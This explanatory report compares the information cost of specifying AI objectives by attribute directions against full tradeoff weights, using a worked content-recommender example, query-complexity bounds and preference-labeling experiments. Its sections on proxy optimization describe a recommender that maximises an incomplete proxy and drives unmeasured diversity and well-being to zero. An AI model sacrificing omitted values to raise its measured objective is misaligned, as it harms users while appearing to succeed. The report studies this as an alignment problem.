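# Is knowing the direction of improvement cheaper than specifying values in full?

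## What does it mean to know only the direction of improvement?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. A designer has to give the system an objective, but people care about more things than anyone can write down, so in practice the objective is a proxy, a simplified stand-in for what people value. Proxies are common outside AI too. For example, schools care about education but measure test scores. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth describes a university department that maximises its publication count. At first its research improves. Then the staff run short of time and publish many variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while significance and originality fall.

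An AI system with an incomplete objective can go wrong in the same way, because it can sacrifice whatever the objective omits to increase what the objective includes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled this mathematically and proved that, under certain conditions, the losses eventually outweigh the gains.

A complete statement of what people value would solve the problem, but it would have to include exchange rates between everything they value, such as how much content diversity to give up for a unit of ad revenue. One proposed solution requires much less information. People list the things they care about and say whether more or less of each is better. Under this no-worsening rule, the system may change the world only if nothing on the list ends up worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a related but stricter rule, in which the system holds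 everything its proxy omits exactly constant, so that every gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain.

Software engineers already use rules of this kind. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a method for building business AI agents in which a revised agent replaces the current one only if it does at least as well on every family of test scenarios, does better on at least one, and takes no prohibited action. Engineers therefore don't have to decide how much extra accuracy would make up for a broken safety rule.

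### Attributes, directions and a worked example

An attribute is one feature of the world that people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommender, a system that ranks posts for users. Its four attributes are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is their sum. User attention and screen space are limited, so they cap the sum of the squared attributes at 100. Because the attributes are squared, each additional unit uses more of that 100 than the last. Raising an attribute from 2 to 3 uses 5, while raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13.

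They describe the starting point only in words, as a chronological or random ranking that leaves diversity and well-being high. For a numerical example, suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the start is (2, 2, 6, 6), in the order just listed. That state uses 80 of the 100 units of room and is worth 16. The best possible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20, because four numbers with a fixed sum of squares have the largest total when they are equal.

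Suppose community well-being is extremely hard to measure and ad revenue is easy, so the designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, as they do in the original example. A system that maximises the sum of those two ends at about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). Diversity and well-being, which the proxy omits, fall to zero, and the result has a value of 14.1, less than the designers had before they switched the system on.

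The direction of an attribute is whether more of it is better or worse, other things equal, which is one bit of information per attribute. Where more is worse, one can flip the sign so that more is always better. Autor (2016) does this in his MIT lecture notes, *Axioms of Consumer Preference and the Theory of Choice*, by replacing pollution with "less pollution". A value function is monotone if it never falls when an attribute moves in its good direction. Researchers who train AI systems on several objectives at once commonly assume monotonicity. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, call the assumption natural because more reward on one objective should not make a user worse off, provided it doesn't reduce the reward on another.

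A tradeoff weight is how much of one attribute is worth giving up for a unit of another, at a given state. In the recommender, every weight is 1 at every state because true value is a plain sum. The weights are separate from the rates at which the platform lets one attribute be exchanged for another. At the start, cutting diversity from 6 to 5 frees 11 units of room, and raising ad revenue from 2 to 3 takes only 5. Engineers can learn this by studying the platform, but whether the swap is worth making is a question about values, which designers often answer by trial and error. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual routine, using the example of a reservoir with a power plant. The engineers attach a large penalty to floods and a reward to electricity, run the system, and adjust the numbers until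 the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this leaves engineers guessing at tradeoffs that someone else, such as a government, should decide.

Directions alone are enough to compare some states. One state dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The state (4, 2, 6, 6) dominates the starting state because ad revenue is higher and nothing else is worse. This improvement is possible because the starting state has 20 units of slack, or unused room. The frontier consists of the feasible states that no other feasible state dominates. In the recommender, these are the states that use exactly 100 units, and improving one attribute from any of them means worsening another.

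| State (revenue, quality, diversity, well-being) | Room used | True value | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 80 | 16 | the start itself |
| (4, 2, 6, 6) | 92 | 18 | dominates the start |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 100 | 20 | neither dominates the other |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 100 | 16 | neither dominates the other |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 100 | 14.1 | neither dominates the other |
| (10, 0, 0, 0) | 100 | 10 | neither dominates the other |

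The best state does not dominate the start. It takes one unit each from diversity and well-being, so a no-worsening rule forbids it.

"Worse" also needs a point of comparison, the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent may be penalized for changes it did not cause, as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) points out. Another option is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The paper uses a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. In the recommender, nothing changes unless the system changes it, so the starting state and the never-acted state are both (2, 2, 6, 6). The stepwise baseline differs even here because it rises as outcomes improve, so once ad revenue has reached 4, a rule built on it would forbid going back to 3.

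All of these are baselines for separate attributes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead uses a single number, the expected value of the future if nobody deploys the agent, and calls any performance below it detrimental. By that standard (5, 5, 5, 5) is not detrimental, since its total of 20 is more than 16. But applying the standard requires someone who can add up the attributes.

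### Levels of knowledge about value

The directions of improvement are the least one can know about value and still rank any options. They rank (4, 2, 6, 6) above the start, but they leave the start and (5, 5, 5, 5) unranked, which is different from calling the two equally good. A preference with such gaps is called incomplete. The gaps can be large. Directions don't rank (10, 0, 0, 0) below (5, 5, 5, 5), because both lie on the frontier, even though the first is worth half as much as the second. Teoh and colleagues note that the undominated options include a best one for any monotone value function, but that there can be far too many of them to learn or search through.

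Even a very loose bound on tradeoffs can settle a comparison that directions alone cannot. Suppose that, besides the directions, people know only that a unit of one attribute is never worth more than twice a unit of another, at any state. The move from the start to (5, 5, 5, 5) gains six units and loses two. Even if the lost units count double, the gain is six and the loss is four, so the move is an improvement.

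A complete ranking of states goes further by specifying, for any two states, which is better or whether they are equally good. This knowledge is ordinal because it doesn't include how much better one state is than another, but it is enough to pick the best state whenever the outcomes are certain.

A cardinal scale also measures how much better one state is than another, so it can answer questions about risk and intensity. The sum of the four attributes and the cube of that sum rank every state identically, but they disagree about whether to stay at the start or take a coin flip between (5, 5, 5, 5) and (10, 0, 0, 0). By the sum, the flip has an expected value of 15 against a certain 16 for staying, so staying is better. By the cube, the flip has an expected value of 4,500 against 4,096, so flipping is better. A ranking of states that are certain to occur cannot decide between the two measures.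 In decision theory, Neth notes, a utility function is normally unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means one may only multiply it by a positive constant and add another constant, not cube it.

### A complete ranking already contains the tradeoffs

Judging whether one option is better or worse than another can involve tradeoffs, so it is a mistake to treat tradeoffs as only a matter of how much better it is. A common way of talking about AI training data encourages this mistake. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can be sure of finding the language model people like most, and explains that "ordinal data lacks the information needed to resolve tradeoffs". In the paper's example, counting wins picks the wrong model, because one model wins on two prompts out of three through better style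 while its rival wins on the third by removing a dangerous medical error.

The theorem is correct, but it covers only comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. In the vocabulary of this topic, each prompt is an attribute, and the data give the direction of improvement on each one. The data don't include comparisons of whole models across prompts. Those comparisons would also be ordinal, and a full ranking of whole models would identify the best one available. (Whitfill and Slocum's models can randomise their answers, so under the standard axioms the paper assumes, a ranking of all of them would even yield the cardinal scale.) The lack of such comparisons has practical effects. During one training run, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss, a measure of error, on 100 held-out examples. It fell overall, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training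 was making tradeoffs between examples, and the data contained no information about whether those tradeoffs were good.

Economists have long worked with rankings of this kind, and they call a tradeoff weight the marginal rate of substitution. In an example from Autor's notes, a student is indifferent between six hours of sleep with 50 points on a problem set and five hours with 60 points. Near those combinations, an hour of sleep is worth 10 points to her. The rate may differ elsewhere, so it always applies to a particular state. To find it, we need to know only which combinations she ranks as equal, not how happy each one makes her.

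The proof that amounts drop out is short, and Autor (2025), in *Consumer preference and the theory of choice*, gives it as an application of the chain rule. Let $f(x, y)$ represent someone's ranking, and let $g$ be any smooth, strictly increasing function, so that $g(f(x, y))$ represents the same ranking with different numbers. Along a curve of equally good combinations,

$$-\frac{dy}{dx} = \frac{g'(f)\, f_x}{g'(f)\, f_y} = \frac{f_x}{f_y}.$$

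The factor $g'$ cancels. In the recommender example, the sum and its cube evaluate the coin flip differently, but both give an exchange rate of one unit of diversity for one unit of revenue. The argument requires a smooth ranking. Someone who would not give up any well-being for any amount of revenue can have a complete ranking that settles every tradeoff but has no finite exchange rate between the two.

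Directions of improvement mainly lack completeness. They also lack amounts, but a designer who faces no risk can do without those.

### Two things called direction

"The direction of improvement" can also mean whether the world as a whole is getting better. Neth considers a strategy that relies on this, called "chill optimization". Designers build the best proxy they can, let the system maximise it, and stop when things start getting worse overall. Then they build a better proxy and repeat. The strategy assumes only that they know whether true value is going up or down, so they don't have to measure every attribute or assign weights.

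Suppose the recommender raises ad revenue and engagement quality together, first by using up the slack and then by reducing diversity and well-being equally. True value rises from 16 to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), falls to 16 at (7, 7, 1, 1), and ends at 14.1. An overseer who can tell only whether the total is rising or falling would halt the system at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state. A no-worsening rule with the start as its baseline would halt it earlier, when diversity was about to drop below 6.

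The overseer does better because the overall verdict contains much more information than the direction of each attribute. Between the end of the slack and (5, 5, 5, 5), two attributes rise and two fall, so calling the change an improvement requires weighing them, even if only tacitly. A person who could give the verdict for every pair of states would have a complete ranking, and with it every tradeoff weight. Knowing the direction of an attribute requires no weighing, since a person can know that diversity is good without knowing how much of anything else to give up for it.

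It is also hard to judge correctly whether things have improved overall. Neth points out that the harm may arrive late or fall on things nobody can measure, and that value may drop for reasons unrelated to the system, such as a natural disaster. Stopping at the first decline doesn't guarantee any gain either, since true value might fall from the first step.

### How much of value must a designer specify?

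Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argued that a designer must capture human values almost completely, because a mind with all of them except our dislike of repetition might replay a single optimised experience forever. Proponents of the no-worsening rule hope that a designer can instead list attributes, use one bit for each to record which direction is better, and forbid making any of them worse.

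The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky's other cases are a mind that values the feeling of discovery without real discoveries, and one that makes discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. In each case a whole dimension of value is missing. These cases give strong reason to worry that a list of values is incomplete, but they don't settle whether anyone needs exact weights for the values on it.

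A recent formal argument for near-complete specification has a similar gap. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound on the information a designer must supply before a very capable agent can safely maximise a fixed objective over outcomes. For a coding agent, they estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would have to cover perhaps millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices prove unattainable. But the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes that share a value, but they keep the groups independent. Knowing directions of improvement violates that assumption, because an outcome that dominates another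 is at least as good, and one bit about whether more diversity is better gives information about every pair of outcomes that differ only in diversity.

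## How many questions do directions take, and how many do tradeoff weights take?

Directions might save a lot of work, because a designer can learn about many pairs of outcomes from one bit. We can measure how much by counting the bits needed. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so somebody has to answer at least as many yes-or-no questions as there are bits.

Each attribute has one direction, which takes one bit to record, so 20 attributes take 20 bits. Asking "other things equal, would more of this be better?" once for each attribute, 20 questions in all, is enough to collect them.

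For the weights, suppose at first that true value is a weighted sum with the same weights at every state, as in the recommender. Only the ratios between weights matter, so we can give the most important attribute a weight of 1, which leaves 19 weights between 0 and 1. Fixing one of them to within 1% means choosing among 100 values, and that takes about 6.6 bits. In general, $L$ attributes at precision $e$ need about

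$$(L-1)\log_2\frac{1}{e}$$

bits, which is 126 for 20 attributes at 1%. That is about six times the cost of the directions. (The weights come on top of the directions, so the two together take 146 bits.) The factor depends on the precision and hardly at all on the number of attributes. At 10% precision it is about three, and at 0.1% it is between nine and ten.

Questions about tradeoffs can be an efficient way to get these bits. If ad revenue has a weight of 1, the first question could be whether it is worth giving up a unit of diversity for half a unit of revenue. A yes means diversity has a weight below 0.5, and the next question would be about a quarter of a unit of revenue. Seven questions narrow the weight to within 1%, so 19 weights take 133 questions. If value is a weighted sum, the number of questions is a weak reason to specify only directions.

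### Without the weighted sum

But a weighted sum is a strong assumption, because it implies that a unit of diversity is worth the same whether community well-being is high or has collapsed. Without this assumption, even a very crude value function can take a lot of information to describe. Suppose each attribute is either good or bad, and a rule sorts every combination of attributes into acceptable or unacceptable. Nine attributes have 512 combinations, and an arbitrary rule can sort each one either way, so describing the rule takes 512 bits.

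Knowing the directions eliminates many of these rules, because an acceptable combination must stay acceptable when another attribute changes from bad to good. Of the 16 possible rules for two attributes, only six are monotone in this way: accept everything, accept nothing, require the first attribute, require the second, require both, or require at least one.

The number of monotone rules for $n$ attributes is the $n$th Dedekind number. These numbers are very hard to compute. Jäkel (2023), in *A computation of the ninth Dedekind Number*, found the ninth 32 years after Wiedemann found the eighth. A second team independently reached the same number, as Fihman, Van Hirtum and Plessl (2026) recount in *Statistical Estimation of higher Dedekind Numbers*. The ninth is about $2.86 \times 10^{41}$, or $2^{137.7}$, so monotonicity cuts the description of a nine-attribute rule from 512 bits to about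 138.

| Good-or-bad attributes | Bits for any rule | Number of monotone rules | Bits for a monotone rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 168 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 128 | 2.4 × 10^12 | 41 |
| 9 | 512 | 2.9 × 10^41 | 138 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 8.9 × 10^78 | 262 |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 3.8 × 10^1953 | 6,490 |

The last two rows rest on statistical estimates by Fihman and colleagues, since nobody has computed those numbers exactly.

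Monotonicity removes almost three quarters of the bits at nine attributes and four fifths at 15, but what remains still nearly doubles with each new attribute. This is because many combinations don't dominate one another. For example, there are 126 combinations in which exactly four of the nine attributes are good, and none dominates another, because each has a good attribute that the other lacks. A designer who knows only the directions can therefore accept any selection of them, and these choices account for 126 of the 138 bits. With 20 attributes, 184,756 combinations have exactly ten good attributes, so a monotone rule can take at least 184,756 bits to describe.

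The nine one-bit answers account for at most nine of the 374 bits saved. If each attribute has a fixed direction but nobody knows which, there are at most 2^9 times as many possible rules as when the directions are known, so describing one takes at most nine more bits, or less than 147 in total. The rest of the saving comes from assuming that each attribute has the same direction in all circumstances, which is false of some attributes.

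Learning such a rule from a person takes even more questions than the bit count suggests. In *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, Ersek Uyanık (2023) studied the problem for decision-makers who sort options into good and bad. For each question, the decision-maker is told which criteria an option meets and which it misses, and says whether the option is good enough. Hansel's algorithm, which is optimal in the worst case, needs up to 70 questions for seven criteria, and the formula for that maximum gives 252 for nine. Ersek Uyanık names the number and difficulty of the questions as the main obstacle to using these methods in practice.

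Replacing the rule with weights and a pass mark would take far fewer questions, but weights can express only some rules. Suppose a team accepts a ranking of posts if ad revenue and engagement quality are both high, or if diversity and well-being are both high. It rejects a ranking that has only revenue and diversity, or only quality and well-being. If weights could express this rule, the weights of the two accepted pairs would add up to at least twice the pass mark, and those of the two rejected pairs would add up to less than twice the pass mark. But both totals are the sum of the same four weights, so no set of weights can express the rule.

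Directions therefore take far fewer questions to specify than an arbitrary value function, but only modestly fewer than the weights of a sum. Weights take few questions because the value function is assumed to be additive, and knowing the directions can't replace that assumption. With 20 attributes, a designer who knows every direction but rejects additivity must still supply at least 184,756 bits.

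### Learning the weights at one state

Many rules fall between a weighted sum with fixed weights and an arbitrary rule. For example, the weights may vary smoothly with the state, so they are almost constant near any given state. A designer can then ask for the weights at the current state only, and ask again once the state has changed.

Mathematicians study this problem with a comparison oracle, a source that reports only which of two states is preferred. Optimisation methods had long compared states, but usually by computing a numerical score for each. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) studied the comparison itself. One of its examples is an optician who fits lenses by asking "better or worse?"

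Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, use a complete ranking of states instead of a numerical value function. All the states that rank equal to the current one form a surface, and the normal direction is at right angles to that surface. This report points it toward better states, although the paper points it toward worse ones. In the recommender, the surface through the start contains every state worth 16, and the normal direction is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The sign of each component gives the direction of improvement for that attribute, and the ratio of any two components gives the tradeoff weight between them, so the normal direction determines all the tradeoffs at that state.

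To find it, Scheinberg and Xiong look for changes that make no difference to value. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compare the current state with a slightly different one in which several attributes have changed at once. If the new state is better, the change points to the upper side of the surface, and if it is worse, to the lower side.
2. Pick two changes at right angles and consider all their mixtures, which form a circle. Find a quarter of the circle with an improvement at one end and a worsening at the other. Test the midpoint, keep the half whose ends still disagree, and repeat. This closes in on a neutral change, one that leaves value where it was.
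3. Take the mixture at right angles to that neutral change, pair it with a new change at right angles to everything so far, and search the new circle in the same way. With $d$ attributes, do this until there are $d-1$ neutral changes, all at right angles to one another.
4. Only one line is at right angles to all of them, and the normal direction lies along it. One last comparison determines which way along the line is better.

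The paper starts from randomly chosen changes, but the recommender example is easier to follow if each starting change raises a single attribute. The first search covers the circle of changes that mix revenue and quality, and finds that swapping one unit for one unit is neutral, (1, −1, 0, 0). The second finds that a unit each of revenue and quality offsets two units of diversity, (1, 1, −2, 0). The third finds that a unit each of those three attributes offsets three units of the fourth, (1, 1, 1, −3). Only multiples of (1, 1, 1, 1) are at right angles to all three neutral changes, so the four weights are equal.

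If $e$ is the largest acceptable distance between the estimated and true normal directions, both of length 1, the procedure takes at most

$$(d-1)\left\lceil \log_2\frac{51\sqrt{d-1}}{e}\right\rceil + 1$$

comparisons. For 20 attributes and an error of 0.01, that is 286. Scheinberg and Xiong also prove that any method that guarantees this accuracy must use more than $(d-1)\log_2(1/\pi e) - 1$ comparisons, which means at least 94 in the same case. The argument is that each answer at best halves the set of normal directions that fit the answers so far, and after too few halvings two quite different directions still fit. The upper bound grows as $d\log(d/e)$ and the lower one as $d\log(1/e)$, so there is little left to gain. At about the same time, Tao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons*, closed the gap up to a constant factor for smooth value functions,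 with a randomised method that needs on the order of $d\log(1/e)$ comparisons.

Tao and colleagues show that a randomised test can check a proposed set of weights, rather than find one, with a number of comparisons that doesn't depend on the number of attributes. The constant in their algorithm works out at 3,516 comparisons for a two-in-three chance of a correct verdict. Compared with Scheinberg and Xiong's guarantee at an error of 0.01, the test saves questions only when there are more than about 200 attributes.

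The direction questions are still useful after the weights have been learned this way. An error of 0.01 applies to the normal direction as a whole, so an attribute whose component is smaller than that can get the wrong sign. A system that trusted the estimate might then reduce an attribute that people slightly value. Asking one extra question per attribute, about its direction, prevents this.

### What the procedure assumes

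The ranking has to be complete, because someone whose preferences have gaps won't be able to answer some questions. The answers must also contain no errors.

Equally good states must form a surface that is smooth at the current state. This excludes someone who judges a platform only by its worst attribute, because when all attributes are equal, lowering any one of them makes the platform worse, but raising only one doesn't make it better. It also excludes someone who would not trade away well-being for any amount of revenue, because that person considers two states equally good only if they match in both revenue and well-being.

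The surface may curve, but the more it curves, the closer together the compared states must be. Scheinberg and Xiong measure curvature by the largest ball that can touch the surface at the current state from either side without crossing it. For 20 attributes and an error of 0.01, the guarantee holds only if the two states differ by less than 0.03% of that ball's radius. In the recommender the surface is flat, so the states can be any distance apart. Where the curvature is unknown, a second version of the procedure finds a suitable distance using about twice as many comparisons. This version assumes preferences are convex, which means that if two states are each at least as good as the current one, so is any mixture of them.

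### From local weights to the best state

A system can use local weights to choose which way to move. Scheinberg and Xiong's method reaches a nearly best state by repeatedly estimating the normal direction, taking a step along it, and returning to the nearest feasible state if the step has left the feasible set. It uses one extra comparison per step to keep track of the best state so far. If $D$ is the distance from the start to the best state and $e$ is now the acceptable shortfall, also measured as a distance, the method takes on the order of $D^2/e^2$ steps and $dD^2/e^2$ comparisons, ignoring logarithms. This result requires convexity and a condition that the surfaces may become sharply curved only near the best state.

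Even the recommender, which starts about 4.5 units from (5, 5, 5, 5), can need 480 steps and 25,440 comparisons to guarantee a final value of at least 19 out of 20 in the worst case. However, a designer who knew that value was a weighted sum would need to find the normal direction only once, which takes at most 43 comparisons at an error of 0.01. The system could then work out the best state from the limits on attention and screen space, and would end with a value of about 19.999. Most of the 25,440 comparisons are therefore needed only because the weights might change along the way.

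Other methods use the comparisons to rule out regions where the best state can't be. When preferences are convex, each normal direction defines a flat cut through the current state, with the best state on a known side, so a system can discard the other side and repeat. Scheinberg and Xiong give a figure of roughly $d^2$ comparisons, which grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required, so the approach suits problems with few attributes. This is a large improvement on the roughly $d^4$ comparisons that Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2021) proved for a similar method five years earlier in *Smooth Convex Optimization using Sub-Zeroth-Order Oracles*.

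Asking for numerical scores instead of comparisons would not reduce the number of queries much. *Acceleration Exists! Optimization Problems When Oracle Can Only Compare Objective Function Values* (Lobanov, Gasnikov and Krasnov, 2024) presents a method that adjusts one attribute at a time and uses comparisons to find the best setting for each. Up to a logarithmic factor, it needs no more queries than similar methods that can measure exactly how fast value changes with each attribute. This fits the earlier point that a complete ranking already contains the tradeoffs.

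### When answers are less reliable near a tie

Errors are the most serious threat to these low counts. If each answer is right with some fixed probability above one half, and repeated answers are independent, asking each question several times and taking the majority answer restores the guarantees with moderately more questions. But people probably make more errors when the options are closer in value. Jamieson and colleagues model this, and in the standard case, where an answer's advantage over guessing is proportional to the difference in value, they prove that after $T$ questions no method can guarantee an expected shortfall in value that shrinks faster than $\sqrt{d/T}$. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth then takes 100 times as many questions. With perfect answers, making the normal direction ten times as accurate takes only three or four more comparisons per attribute.

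This affects weights much more than directions. The search for a neutral change repeatedly halves the range of possible answers, so its later questions compare nearly equal options, which people are most likely to get wrong. A question about direction can use as large a change as the designer likes. If people find it hard to say whether slightly more diversity would be better, the designer can ask about twice as much.

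For someone who can reliably compare mixed changes, finding the weights at one state doesn't take many more questions than finding the signs. With 20 attributes, the weights take between 94 and 286 questions and the signs take 20. But the weights require a different kind of question. Suppose two people both want more diversity, but one values it a thousand times as much as revenue and the other a thousandth as much. They will give the same answer to every question about diversity alone, so no number of direction questions can determine a weight. Someone has to judge a change that makes one attribute better and another worse, which is the judgment the no-worsening rule is supposed to spare them.

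## What do the two kinds of judgment cost when people give them?

A count of questions leaves out how hard each one is to answer. People may take longer to judge how much better one option is than to judge which is better, and they may make more mistakes. Whitfill and Slocum collected both kinds of judgment on more than 25,000 items, each a prompt with two AI responses. For each item, one of five labelers chose the better response and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one, though they didn't actually pay anything.

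The labelers said that judging how much better one response was took roughly 6 to 10% longer per item than just choosing the better one. The figure is anecdotal, but a small increase is plausible because a labeler has to read both responses either way. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites a cost of $0.0022 per token (a word or part of one) and a speed of 260 tokens a minute for human labeling. At those rates, comparing two responses of 200 tokens each takes about a minute and a half and costs 88 cents. Judging how much better one is would add five to nine cents.

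### What plain choices leave out

Whitfill and Slocum wanted the amounts because of their impossibility theorem. In their example, model A's medical correction is worth 100 to the developer and each of model B's two gains in style is worth 0.2, so A is much better. A second developer, whose users never act on medical advice, might value the correction at only 0.1.

| | Medical prompt | Style prompt 1 | Style prompt 2 | Better model |
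|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | A by 100 | B by 0.2 | B by 0.2 | A |
| Second developer | A by 0.1 | B by 0.2 | B by 0.2 | B |
| Labels from either | A | B | B | unknown |

The two developers give identical labels, so any training method that uses only the labels picks the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them. The theorem's proof is this argument with two prompts. More labels of the same kind or a better algorithm wouldn't help.

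Plain choices do contain tradeoffs within one response. If one response is more accurate and the other is friendlier, a labeler who picks the accurate one has weighed accuracy against friendliness. A direction requires no such weighing, and it applies to every prompt, so a designer has to ask for it only once. (It doesn't tell a system how accurate a given response is, though, and the labels help with that.)

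The theorem matters only when training can't improve everything at once. If some feasible model gives the best response to every prompt, people can identify it through plain choices. The evidence that prompts conflict comes from one training run, in which 27% of the held-out examples got worse. A single run doesn't show that a better one would have had to make the same examples worse.

Comparing whole models would supply the missing tradeoffs, but Whitfill and Slocum say a labeler might need weeks to decide between two commercial models. Dollar amounts take less work because a developer can add them up across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough of these amounts, training finds the best model. Their proof assumes that a model's value is a sum over prompts and that a dollar is worth the same throughout, so saving this work again depends on additivity.

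### Can choice frequencies show how strong a preference is?

Most training methods try to infer strength from choices. They rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing response $A$ over response $B$ depends on the gap between their utilities:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}.$$

The gap is 1 if people choose $A$ 73% of the time and 2 if they choose it 88% of the time. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that models often learn the strength of preferences this way in ordinary training, helped by their inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to generalise in certain ways.

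Whitfill and Slocum object that how often people prefer a response can misrepresent how much the preference matters. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct health information to dangerous advice, so the model assigns the two choices similar gaps. Hundreds of repeated choices might separate 99% from 99.9%, but the difference would mainly reflect how obvious the better response is. Preference datasets also typically contain only one choice per pair.

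This objection is strong, but some of the paper's statistical evidence is weaker. The stated amounts cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution, which Whitfill and Slocum count against Bradley-Terry. But the logistic noise in that model applies to repeated judgments of the same pair, and the model doesn't restrict how the gaps vary from one pair to another.

They also trained one model on choices and another on amounts, then tested how well each predicted the amounts on new items. The model trained on amounts had a 55.92% lower mean squared error. They argue that the errors would have been similar if the amounts had added only noise. But a model trained to minimise squared error on the amounts can learn their typical size, which gives it an advantage on this test even if the differences in strength are pure noise.

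There may be easier ways to measure how strong a preference is. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that recording how long people take to choose requires essentially no extra effort, and that psychologists have linked these times to strength of preference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a method using choices alone can't always adapt to a new person's values, but that adding response times solves this problem if decisions follow a standard psychological model. Response times might share a weakness with frequencies, though, because a labeler may spot a spelling mistake just as quickly as a dangerous dose.

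People can also give a graded label, such as "slightly better" or "much better". The models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) predicted such grades to within one level about 85% of the time. However, grades can't be added up across prompts, because a grade of five isn't necessarily worth five times as much as a grade of one.

### Do the amounts lead to better models?

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could judge each model as a whole. Training on choices alone favoured the model the labeler preferred in 83.3% of 401 trials, and training on amounts did so in 90.3%. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, training on amounts was right in 91.7% and training on choices in 33.3%. Either answer counted as right when the labeler was indifferent. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded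 the one that looked promising, which may have inflated the difference between the methods.

In a simulation where a scoring model supplied the labels, training on amounts gave a 50% higher average score than training on choices. It also did better after 2,000 steps than training on choices did after 14,000. But these amounts contained no human error, so the result shows what amounts could add if people stated them perfectly.

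With human labels the gains were smaller:

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by an AI | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the difference is substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference is style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

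Training on amounts got about as many responses right overall, but it got more of the important ones right and fewer of the stylistic ones. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 55% higher, a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning differed by less than half a point. The paper gives no error bars for these results. The size of the differences depends on how far training may move the model from its starting point. In the test weighted by stated amount, the advantage was 28 points at the loosest setting and five at the tightest. No replication or direct rebuttal seems to have appeared by late 2026.

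### Comparing two things and scoring each one

Whitfill and Slocum's labelers compared two responses before they stated an amount. Scoring items one at a time is a different task. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) measured how demanding it is in seven experiments. In each, they randomly assigned 100 online workers either to give every item a number or to pick the item with the larger number from each pair.

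Workers who compared finished sooner in every experiment. For estimating distances between cities, the median was 84 seconds against 305. But these times cover the whole task, and a worker who compared gave only one answer for every two items. (The response counts in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which reanalysed six of the experiments, fit this.) Dividing the median time by the number of answers gives a different picture:

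| Task | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per score | Error, comparing | Error, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of taglines | 50 | 34 | 29% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 36 | 66 | 40% | 46% |
| Ages from photographs | 6 | 7 | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 11 | 19 | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 13 | 13 | 20% | 31% |
| Relevance of search results | 11 | 9 | 22% | 27% |

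Making a single comparison was much faster than giving a score in two tasks, slower in two, and about as fast in the others. The time saved came mostly from giving fewer answers.

The advantage in accuracy is more consistent. To make the errors comparable, Shah and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons and counted how many were wrong. For taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, they counted disagreements between workers instead. Direct comparisons did better in every task, including the seventh, estimating the areas of circles, where the error rate was 6% for direct comparisons and 18% for scores. If people compared items by scoring each one in their heads, the error rates should have been about equal.

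One comparison gives only one bit, but combining several workers' comparisons can recover amounts. Shah and colleagues pooled five workers at a time and estimated the numbers with a model similar to Bradley-Terry. For distances, the squared error was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from scores. For spelling mistakes, the errors were about equal, at 0.358 and 0.350. Shah and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, which method is more accurate depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, not on the number of items or answers.

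More recent evidence on AI-related tasks is similar but limited. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, asked eight people to judge how well captions described images. Comparisons were faster on average and people agreed more, but eight raters are too few to estimate the time saved with much confidence.

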